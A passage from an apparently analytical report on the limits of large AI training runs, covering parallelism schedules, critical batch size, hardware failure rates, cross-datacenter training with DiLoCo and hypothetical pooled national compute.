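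Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication, but chips can spend a lot of time waiting. The chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers therefore cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another, as on an assembly line. With a simple schedule,

idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + pieces)

With eight stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time when there are eight pieces and 18% when there are 32. Better schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as stages.

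Large runs combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of the number of divisions each method makes, while the traffic is closer to the sum. The Falcon-180B run, for example, used 64 copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline stages of eight chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

The most detailed public account of a much larger cluster is Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test with about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Meta divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, and each group trained its own copy of a model with several trillion parameters. A message takes about 30 times as long to reach a GPU in another building as one in the same rack, so Meta kept each copy inside one building. Only the gradients had to travel between buildings, once per step, and a step took about 20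 seconds.

Each chip's share of that exchange is small. Every copy has to receive roughly two numbers per parameter. For a model with one trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 4 terabytes, or about 0.5 gigabytes for each of the copy's 8,192 chips. At the roughly 40 gigabytes per second that Salpekar and colleagues measured, the exchange would take about 12 milliseconds.

### Why larger batches stop helping

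The simplest way to use more chips is to add copies of the model. If the batch stays the same size, each copy gets fewer tokens per step, eventually too few to keep its chips busy. If the batch grows with the number of copies, every chip stays as busy as before and the run needs fewer steps.

Larger batches help because a gradient is only an estimate of the best change to the parameters, and averaging over more text makes it more accurate. Beyond a certain point the estimate is already good, and more text hardly improves it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the tradeoff with a formula. To reach a given quality of model,

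tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and steps. If a developer then quadruples both the chips and the batch, the run needs five times the minimum tokens and 1.25 times the minimum steps. It takes 2.5 times as much computation as before but finishes only 1.6 times as fast, so most of the added computing power is wasted.

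The critical batch size isn't fixed. Bergsma and colleagues found that it grows with the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. They also quote a rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted to a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × tokens^0.47

Epoch AI quotes the same rule with a factor of 17.75. For a run on 33 trillion tokens, its version gives a batch size of 40 million tokens instead of 52 million. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at 20% extra data, lower than the 100% that Bergsma and colleagues use.

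Developers have moved to much larger batches. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B trained with batches of about 4 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens with batches of up to 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If Zhang's rule holds at that scale and the extra data follows the formula above, DeepSeek needed roughly 40% more data than it would have with very small batches. This estimate is a long extrapolation from a tiny model, and DeepSeek's choices probably reduced the extra data it needed.

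One of those choices was to start with small batches and increase them. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size rises during a run. By increasing the batch size during training, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to slightly better quality in 43% fewer steps. DeepSeek also used Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into parameter updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon keeps working well at batch sizes where AdamW, the usual method, gets worse.

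The batch can therefore grow as runs get larger, but more slowly than the runs do. Developers usually increase parameters and tokens together, so a run with 10 times as many FLOP has about 3.2 times as many tokens. Under Zhang's rule, its batch could be 1.7 times as large, so it would need about 1.8 times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, the chips would have to complete each step almost twice as fast.

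### Time lost to moving data

Dividing a step among more chips also increases the total data they have to move. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length *n* takes about 2*n*³ operations but only about 3*n*² reads and writes. If eight chips share the multiplication and each takes a block with sides half as long, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so together they move twice as much data as one chip would.

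A chip multiplying large blocks can fetch the next numbers before it finishes, but with small blocks it finishes the arithmetic first and has to wait. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic has to wait for its own memory when the blocks' sides are shorter than about 900 numbers. Links between chips are slower than a chip's memory, so exchanging data between chips without waiting requires even larger blocks.

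Communication between chips can slow a training run well before it reaches 100,000 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss supercomputer. The network had enough capacity, but many small exchanges were slowing the run because each one has a fixed delay. The engineers combined them into fewer, larger exchanges. After this and other fixes, scaling efficiency was around 80% at 4,096 GPUs, so about a fifth of the potential speedup was still lost. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. By the six-operations rule, that is about 300 trillion operations per second, or about 31% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

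### The minimum duration of a step

Each training step takes some minimum time, no matter how many chips share it. The layers have to run in order, first forward and then backward, and each multiplication and exchange takes a few microseconds even when there is almost nothing to compute or send. This limits the size of a run that has to finish by a certain date.

Epoch AI's example model has 120 layers and two multiplications per layer in each direction, so each training step requires 480 multiplications in a row. If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is enough for about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 7 × 10^15 tokens. The calculation assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio, so the model would have nearly 400 trillion parameters. The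 six-operations formula then gives a limit of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Steps in Meta's test took 20 seconds, more than 4,000 times as long as this minimum. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is therefore far from being the limiting factor.

### The 2024 estimate of the efficient limit

Adding chips makes a run inefficient long before it makes the run impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on different numbers of chips and searched for the best way to divide the work among them. They defined the efficient limit as the run size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100s, the limit was 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models.

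At the time, the largest known run was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach the limit in around three years. The largest known run is now 10 times as large, but still only 1/40 of the limit. Reaching the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take 2.6 million H100s at their 16-bit peak, or about 7 million at 35% utilization. No site has that many, so moving data shouldn't prevent a run from using an entire site, provided the site's network is as good as the one in the simulation.

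The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, most of all the one about batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that GPUs never fail, that NVLink connects only eight of them, and that batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. In their simplified formula, the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of the batch size. When they used a rule published by DeepSeek, under which the batch grows faster, the limit rose to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. Epoch AI got 3 × 10^30 FLOP with Zhang's rule.

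DeepSeek's recent batches are about twice the size given by Zhang's rule, so 3 × 10^30 seems closer to current practice than 2 × 10^28. This is only indirect evidence, since DeepSeek may have accepted some wasted computation to finish sooner.

In the simulation, connecting every H100 at NVLink speed raised the limit for ordinary models 20-fold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. A rack with 72 connected GPUs is a step in that direction. But faster chips also need faster links to be fully used. The simulated limit was slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because the H100's memory and connections hadn't improved as much as its arithmetic speed.

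Network latency has hardly improved. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues at OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers, reports delays of 5.1 to 6.5 microseconds between GPUs on a new network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 9 microseconds included about 4.5 for the multiplication and about 4.5 for the network. The new measurements would lower the latency limit a little, but increasing the batch size from 4 million to 94.4 million tokens in the calculation above raises it more than 500-fold.

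### How often large runs break down

Failures are a more pressing problem than data movement. In ordinary training, all the chips must work at the same time. If one fails, the whole run stops while engineers or software replace the faulty machine, and then every chip reloads the last saved copy of the model.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024 and had hundreds of unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults. Later runs of moderate size lost little time to failures. ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time for three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% productive time for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

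At that rate, a single server would interrupt a job about once every 435 days. If servers fail independently, the time between interruptions is 435 days divided by the number of servers. With eight GPUs per server, a job on 32,000 GPUs uses 4,000 servers and would be interrupted every 2.6 hours. A job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes.

Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs is much worse, at one failure every 18 minutes. Part of the difference could be because a larger cluster has more network equipment per GPU and may have newer, less tested hardware. The table extrapolates both rates to other cluster sizes.

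| GPUs in the run | At the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job | At Meta's rate for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 5.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 56 minutes |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 400,000 | 13 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Setting up the connections between GPUs took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at that size took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart each time, only 8 minutes would be left for training, or 44% of the time. Some of that time would also go to repeating work done since the last saved copy. At the same failure rate per GPU and the same restart time, a run on 180,000 GPUs would make no progress.

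Salpekar and colleagues' solution is to let the other copies of the model continue when one fails. The run stalls for about three minutes instead of 10, and for the remaining seven minutes of the repair it continues with 11 of its 12 copies:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This figure may be somewhat optimistic. In the test, the run stalled for nearly five minutes in all, about three after the failure and another 100 seconds when the repaired copy rejoined. The figure uses a total of three minutes, which seems to assume that fixes for two faults that each added 45 seconds will work as planned. Using the measured stalls would give about 72%. The test was also short and done only once, and Meta checked the effect on model quality only with 256 GPUs.

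When nothing was failing, each H100 did about 450 trillion operations per second, or 46% of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying by the share of time spent training gives overall utilization of 36% with the new method and 20% with full restarts. Failures can therefore affect the size of a run more than all the delays from moving data.

OpenAI has used even more computing power in one job. Araujo and colleagues describe pre-training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs in a GB200 cluster. The larger job had about 190,000 H100e. The cluster's network sends each message over many paths at once and avoids any that fail. Four switches needed rebooting during the larger job, and the one reboot that Araujo and colleagues describe in detail didn't slow it. In the smaller job, a faulty optical module slowed the entire job by about a quarter for a minute, although it affected only three of its servers. OpenAI's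 *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced the public release of the networking system in May 2026.

Using faster chips reduces the number of failures because a run of a given size needs fewer chips. The Abilene site's 1.02 million H100e come from about 400,000 GPUs. If those fail as often as Meta's H100s, a run on the entire site would have a failure every 4.5 to 13 minutes. If each failure stalled the run for three minutes, it would lose between a quarter and two thirds of its time. Such a run would need more reliable hardware or much faster recovery than Meta has reported.

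Another option is redundancy, in which several groups of GPUs process the same data so that losing one group doesn't stop the step. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this approach for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs. Their method cuts training time by 40–50% compared with simpler forms of duplication, but it still requires two to three times as much computation as a run without failures.

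Some faults corrupt a run's results without stopping it. Google estimated that a chip silently produced wrong numbers every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced 37 interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to numerical problems on seven servers. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values. Finding the cause of such a fault took from several hours to several days. These faults also become more frequent as the number of chips grows, and the longer one goes unnoticed, the more training the developer may have to repeat.

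### How many chips can share a network?

Network designs now allow more chips than any developer is known to have used in one run. Araujo and colleagues describe a design that connects 131,072 GPUs with only two layers of switches. If those GPUs were GB200s, they would equal about 330,000 H100e.

Google has announced larger numbers for its TPU 8t, a chip designed for training. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, write that 9,600 of them form a "superpod" with very fast direct links, and that a single network can connect more than 134,000. The chip's 4-bit peak is 12.6 quadrillion operations per second. If its 8-bit peak is half that, each chip counts as about 3.2 H100e, and 134,000 chips would equal about 430,000 H100e. Google says its software can coordinate more than a million TPUs in one training cluster, which would be over 3 million H100e. This is a claim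 about what the system can do, since Google hasn't described a run of that size.

### Why different makers' chips rarely train together

The world total includes Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, but a developer can't easily combine them in one run. The first obstacle is that each company connects its chips with its own links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and TPUs often have a different network layout too. Chips from different companies can communicate only through the slower general network, which rules out tensor parallelism between them.

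Software is another obstacle to combining different makers' chips in one run. Each maker has its own programs for multiplying matrices and exchanging results, tuned to its own hardware. Google says that code written in common AI programming frameworks can run on TPUs, which makes it easier to move a run from one kind of chip to another. Using both kinds at once also requires the two systems to exchange gradients in a compatible format and coordinate their response when a machine fails. Small differences in rounding can also cause a mixture-of-experts model to send the same token to different experts on different chips.

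The chips also differ in speed, which causes the same waste as mixing Nvidia generations at Colossus 1. If a GB200 and a Trainium2 get equal amounts of work, the pair performs like two Trainium2s and loses almost 60% of its nominal computing power.

Data parallelism can avoid much of this difficulty. A developer could keep each copy of the model on one kind of chip, give the faster copies more of the batch, and exchange only gradients between them. Araujo and colleagues' network system already works with network cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which solves part of the connection problem, but each cluster in their tests contains only one type of AI chip. Mixed training is possible with enough engineering work, but a developer with enough chips of one kind has little reason to do that work, because it is usually simpler to train on one kind and use the others for different work.

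### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Everything so far applies mainly to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, some chips run the model to generate attempts at a task, and others use the scored attempts to update its parameters. The updates need the same tight connections as pre-training, but generating attempts doesn't, because each attempt needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model and the copies don't have to communicate.

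The chips that generate attempts receive new parameters and send back the results. A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters takes up a terabyte, which a single 800-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about 10 seconds. The attempts are mostly text, and even a very long one is only a few megabytes, though developers may also send data about how the model produced it.

Waiting is a bigger problem, because some tasks take far longer than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model, Beam, on tasks such as programming and web searches. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. If all the chips had waited for the slowest attempt in every batch, they would have been idle much of the time.

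Beam's developers therefore let the two parts run separately. The generating chips receive new parameters after every update and continue their unfinished attempts with them, so one long attempt can come from several versions of the model. On average, the tokens used for an update came from a version five updates old. Training remained stable, and scores on tests outside the training data improved steadily. The developers had to take precautions, such as recording which experts processed each token so that the training chips would use the same ones.

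Hardware makers have begun to design for this division. Google's TPU 8i, the companion to the 8t, is for generating samples and serving users. It has more memory than the 8t but links fewer chips directly (up to 1,152, compared with 9,600).

In reinforcement learning, a developer can therefore use chips that would help little in pre-training, including older chips, other makers' chips and chips in another data center. The number of useful chips is still limited. If they generate attempts faster than the training chips can process them, the developer has to use larger batches, train on older attempts or discard some. Utilization is also lower than in pre-training, so a given number of H100e usually adds fewer useful FLOP to a run.

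## Can data centers in different places train one model together?

Data centers hundreds of kilometers apart can train one model together in two ways. They can exchange updates after every training step, which requires dedicated fiber-optic cable. Or they can train separately for many steps and then merge their results, which requires far less bandwidth but may make the model somewhat worse. Developers have tried both but, as far as outsiders know, never over long distances at close to the size of a frontier run.

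### Exchanging updates after every step

Synchronous training across sites is data parallelism over a longer distance, with a complete copy of the model at each site. It produces the same result as training at one site, apart from rounding differences.

For two sites, the time each exchange takes is roughly

exchange time ≈ parameters × bits per number / bandwidth + travel time

Take a model with one trillion parameters and two sites 1,100 kilometers apart, about the distance between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Suppose the gradients are 16-bit numbers and a step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's test with 98,000 H100s. Each site then has to send 16 trillion bits per step. A pair of fibers, one for each direction, can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer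 in fiber, so the trip takes 5.5 milliseconds:

(10^12 × 16) / (5.12 × 10^13) + 0.0055 ≈ 0.32 seconds

Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would take only 1.6% longer. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, the same exchange would take 27 minutes, or 80 times as long as the step.

A rate of 800 gigabits per second is realistic for this distance. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer link and found that one wavelength could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or about 830 gigabits.

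### A much larger run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a far more demanding case, in which 23 data centers would sit next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the data centers would use 10 gigawatts and hold 3.7 million GPUs, or about 9.3 million H100e, which is nearly a quarter of all the AI compute sold by autumn 2026.

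The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 30% utilization, the run would take 100 days and about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training used. Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which means 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. It wants the exchanges to add no more than 5% to the run's length, so each must take less than a quarter of a second.

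The sites form a ring 4,800 kilometers long, and each passes partial sums to both neighbors. Every link has to carry about 1.15 petabits (quadrillion bits) per step, which takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second. The signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 214 milliseconds, just under the limit.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but on land it requires only about 120 fiber pairs in one trench. Digging the trench costs far more than the fiber. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole network at $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

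The result depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes. With batches that small, each step would have to take about 0.4 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days, and exchanging gradients would take more than half that time. More fiber could shorten the 190 milliseconds of transmission time but not the 24 milliseconds of latency. The sites could avoid some of the delay by sending the gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for the earlier ones.

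Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, also concluded that the network wouldn't be the main obstacle. It assumed an 11,000-kilometer loop around the United States and two trips around it per step, for a delay of 110 milliseconds. That leaves time for 240 million steps in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, a run limited only by this delay could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The study projected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

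Power was the tighter limit. The study projected that American AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030. Its guess was that the largest company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run, or 8 gigawatts in total. The full range for one run was 2 to 45 gigawatts, or 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The industry has since grown faster than the study's central forecast implied. The 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database already had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power by December 2026.

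Companies still prefer to build one large campus when they can. Links between sites can fail, and training across sites makes it harder to save the model, schedule work and synchronize. A new training method might also need more communication than the links can carry. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for anything above 10 gigawatts.

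Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that synchronous training at a single site was nearing its limit because of power, permits and construction times. But the largest single site has since grown almost 15-fold.

### DiLoCo: merging results every few hundred steps

The alternative is to exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. DiLoCo works in rounds:

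1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, using an ordinary method such as AdamW.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. An "outer optimizer" applies the average change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, the last step is

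new shared parameters = old shared parameters + outer step size × average change

With an outer step size of 1, this averages the sites' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also keeps part of the direction of earlier updates and gives a much better model than plain averaging.

The sites communicate once every *H* steps, so the total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a model on eight groups of chips with 500 times less communication than synchronous training needs, and its quality was about the same. But each exchange still involved the whole model, and the chips had to wait for the exchange to finish.

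In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems. Their version divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. With two fragments and an *H* of 100, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and the sites send 4 bits per parameter.

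In the example with a trillion parameters, sending 4 bits per parameter every 100 steps would require an average of 2 gigabits per second in each direction, compared with 800 for sending 16 bits per parameter at every step. In the paper's simulation, models with 1 to 100 billion parameters needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second with Streaming DiLoCo to keep chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 with synchronous training.

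DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each site must store the old shared parameters and the outer optimizer's momentum. The original version adds 66% to the memory for the parameters and the optimizer. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in the servers' ordinary memory, so the increase on the AI chips is only about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

### How much quality does DiLoCo cost?

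The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss grows with the number of sites. The main evidence is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size and the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in copies has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as ordinary training.

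| Number of sites | Compute lost, by this extrapolation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Only the figure for eight sites comes from experiments. The figure for 10,000 is Epoch AI's extrapolation, and the others follow from the same rule.

More recent results from Google look better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips. The models did about as well on standard tests as synchronously trained models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on the text tests, compared with 70.1 for the synchronous version.

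These tests could easily miss a loss as large as the one Epoch AI calculated. When Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model synchronously on 10 times as many tokens, its average score rose by 6.7 points. At that rate, losing a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by only about 1 point. The scores of two of Google's DiLoCo runs with the same model and number of tokens also differed by 1 point, and the run with simulated hardware failures scored higher. But in longer runs, DiLoCo scored slightly higher than synchronous training, so any disadvantage of DiLoCo may shrink as runs get longer.

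All of these experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs. By the six-operations rule, training a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. No published experiment has measured the penalty from using DiLoCo at frontier scale.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss by changing the algorithm. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes two variants. MuLoCo replaces AdamW with Muon at each site, and IsoLoCo adjusts the averaged change before applying it. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for a better way to combine the sites' changes. Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters, lets the sites' models match only approximately, so that a slow site delays the others less.

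There seems to be little room to compress the updates further. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the model's error on new text by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. In Reddy's simulations, a very small model trained to completion needed 5 bits. One bit was enough for a language model with 70 million parameters, but only early in training.

Reddy also found that training doesn't need a very reliable link. Telecom companies design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time, while the small model lost little when each site missed 2% of the exchanges. But in the language model test, corrupting one in a million of the bits in certain numbers ruined the run. Each of those numbers sets the scale for a whole block of the values that the sites send.

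### Letting sites work at their own pace

In the original DiLoCo and the streaming version, every site must take part in each exchange, so one slow or broken site can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that breaks down can catch up later.

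Google simulated this with 1.2 million chips, each interrupted once a year on average. Eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. Synchronous training spent 58% even if it could continue without the broken chips, and 27% if it couldn't. Google's assumed failure rate is pessimistic. Meta's reported rates work out to one interruption per GPU every 3 to 10 years, so the real advantage may be smaller.

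The groups can also use different chips. In another test, Google combined groups of TPUs from two generations, which differed in speed by 18%, and then artificially added more variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100% with no clear loss of quality. Both chips were Google's own, so the test doesn't show how well TPUs and Nvidia GPUs would work together.

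### What companies have done and what they have announced

| Case | Status | Size | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Completed and released | Perhaps 8,000–83,000 H100e | Nearby buildings |
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | Test | 340 billion parameters | 1,000 km |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | Completed experiment | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions |
| INTELLECT-1 | Completed and released | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Public internet |
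| Microsoft's Fairwater network | Links in place, no published run | About 1.2 million H100e at two sites | About 1,100 km |

Google has the most experience training one large model in several buildings. It reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how far apart they were. Epoch AI describes Gemini 2.5 as trained synchronously across several nearby buildings, probably two to four, a number it inferred from the model's likely size. A run of 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed roughly 18,000 to 180,000 of Google's TPU v5p chips.

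Nvidia tested a much longer distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model synchronously across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. The model was large enough to need a lot of bandwidth, but a test like this doesn't show that the connection would work reliably for months.

Google gave the best demonstration of DiLoCo between real data centers by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, which existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same links.

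Microsoft has built much faster links but has not described a completed run that used them. When it opened the Atlanta site in late 2025, Microsoft said it had deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, some new and some bought years earlier. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the two Fairwater sites about 700 miles apart and reports that the network also reaches older Microsoft supercomputers. Microsoft designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For now, the two sites together have less computing power than Colossus 2 alone.

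Small companies have trained models over the public internet, where bandwidth is much scarcer. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 steps between synchronizations and 8-bit updates. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 7 minutes. The largest such runs that Epoch AI found by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Covenant AI was then training a larger model, with 72 billion parameters.

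Prime Intellect has also used the internet to connect machines for reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across locations. Its INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-sized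 runs over the internet are probably technically feasible but unlikely this decade. A company that can afford that many chips would do better to put them in a few large data centers.

### Linking one company's sites

The most realistic pool is sites that belong to one company. The company can use the same chips and software everywhere, and it doesn't have to show its model to anyone else. Google is in the best position, since it owns the most chips and already has software for training across regions. Google would still have to take the chips away from its cloud customers, its own products and its researchers.

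Building the links probably takes less time than building the sites. Microsoft increased its fiber mileage by more than 25% in one year. New routes across several states need permits, which could take longer, but companies can often use fiber already in the ground. By contrast, a new site that needs at least 200 megawatts from the grid can wait more than 55 months just for the utility to process its request. With DiLoCo, the existing connections may be enough, and the main work is adapting and testing the software. This work is easier before a big run than during one, because a mistake during the run could waste months of computing.

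### Renting from several owners

The five largest sites have about 4.9 million H100e in total, but SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own one each. Combining them would require agreements between the companies as well as network links between the sites.

Training one model across data centers is much easier if one developer rents all the chips. OpenAI already uses Oracle's Abilene site and part of Microsoft's Fairwater network. Both have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so OpenAI could in principle train one model across them. Anthropic would have a harder time combining its sites, because New Carlisle has Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Colossus 1 has Nvidia's.

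The owners would have to make their chips available during the same months, agree to connect their networks, and settle who pays when a failure at one site leaves chips idle at another. Decoupled DiLoCo reduces this idle time, since the other sites keep working. Either method makes the model harder to secure, because every site holds a complete copy. A thief needs access to only one site, and the developer has to trust each owner's staff and equipment.

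A joint run by rival developers is much less likely. They could keep their training data private, because the sites only need to exchange updates. But they would have to share the model's design and much of the training software, and agree on who may sell or modify the result. The gain would also be modest. Two developers with equal numbers of chips could at most double the size of the run, and with DiLoCo the benefit would be closer to a factor of 1.75. Each company would also end up with the same model as its competitor. Chip deals between rivals have so far avoided these problems, because one company rents chips to the other and takes no part in the training.

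### A national pool

A government could try to combine the chips of every company in its country. If the United States had 72% of the 12–16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, its combined supply would have been five to seven times as large as OpenAI's. But most of those chips were in use, and taking them would have interrupted cloud services, advertising systems and AI products. The government would need legal authority to take them or enough money to buy out the existing users.

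Including every site would make little sense because many are small, their chips come from several makers, and DiLoCo loses more compute as the number of sites grows. A pool of the five largest sites would be simpler. By the extrapolation above, it would lose about 27% of its compute to DiLoCo, leaving 3.6 million H100e, or 2.4 times Colossus 2. Fast fiber links could avoid the loss, but the sites' different chips would still make synchronous training difficult. Such a pool is technically plausible, but it would probably require an emergency or a very large government program.

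China's government may find it easier to direct companies to cooperate, but China has far less compute to combine. It had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, split mainly between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

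## How large a run could today's stock support?

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have probably done larger ones since. With the chips running in December 2026, one company could do a run perhaps 4 to 12 times as large as Grok 4's without giving up most of its other work. Putting every chip in the world into the formula gives a run about 440 times as large as Grok 4's, but nobody could carry it out.

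### The largest runs so far

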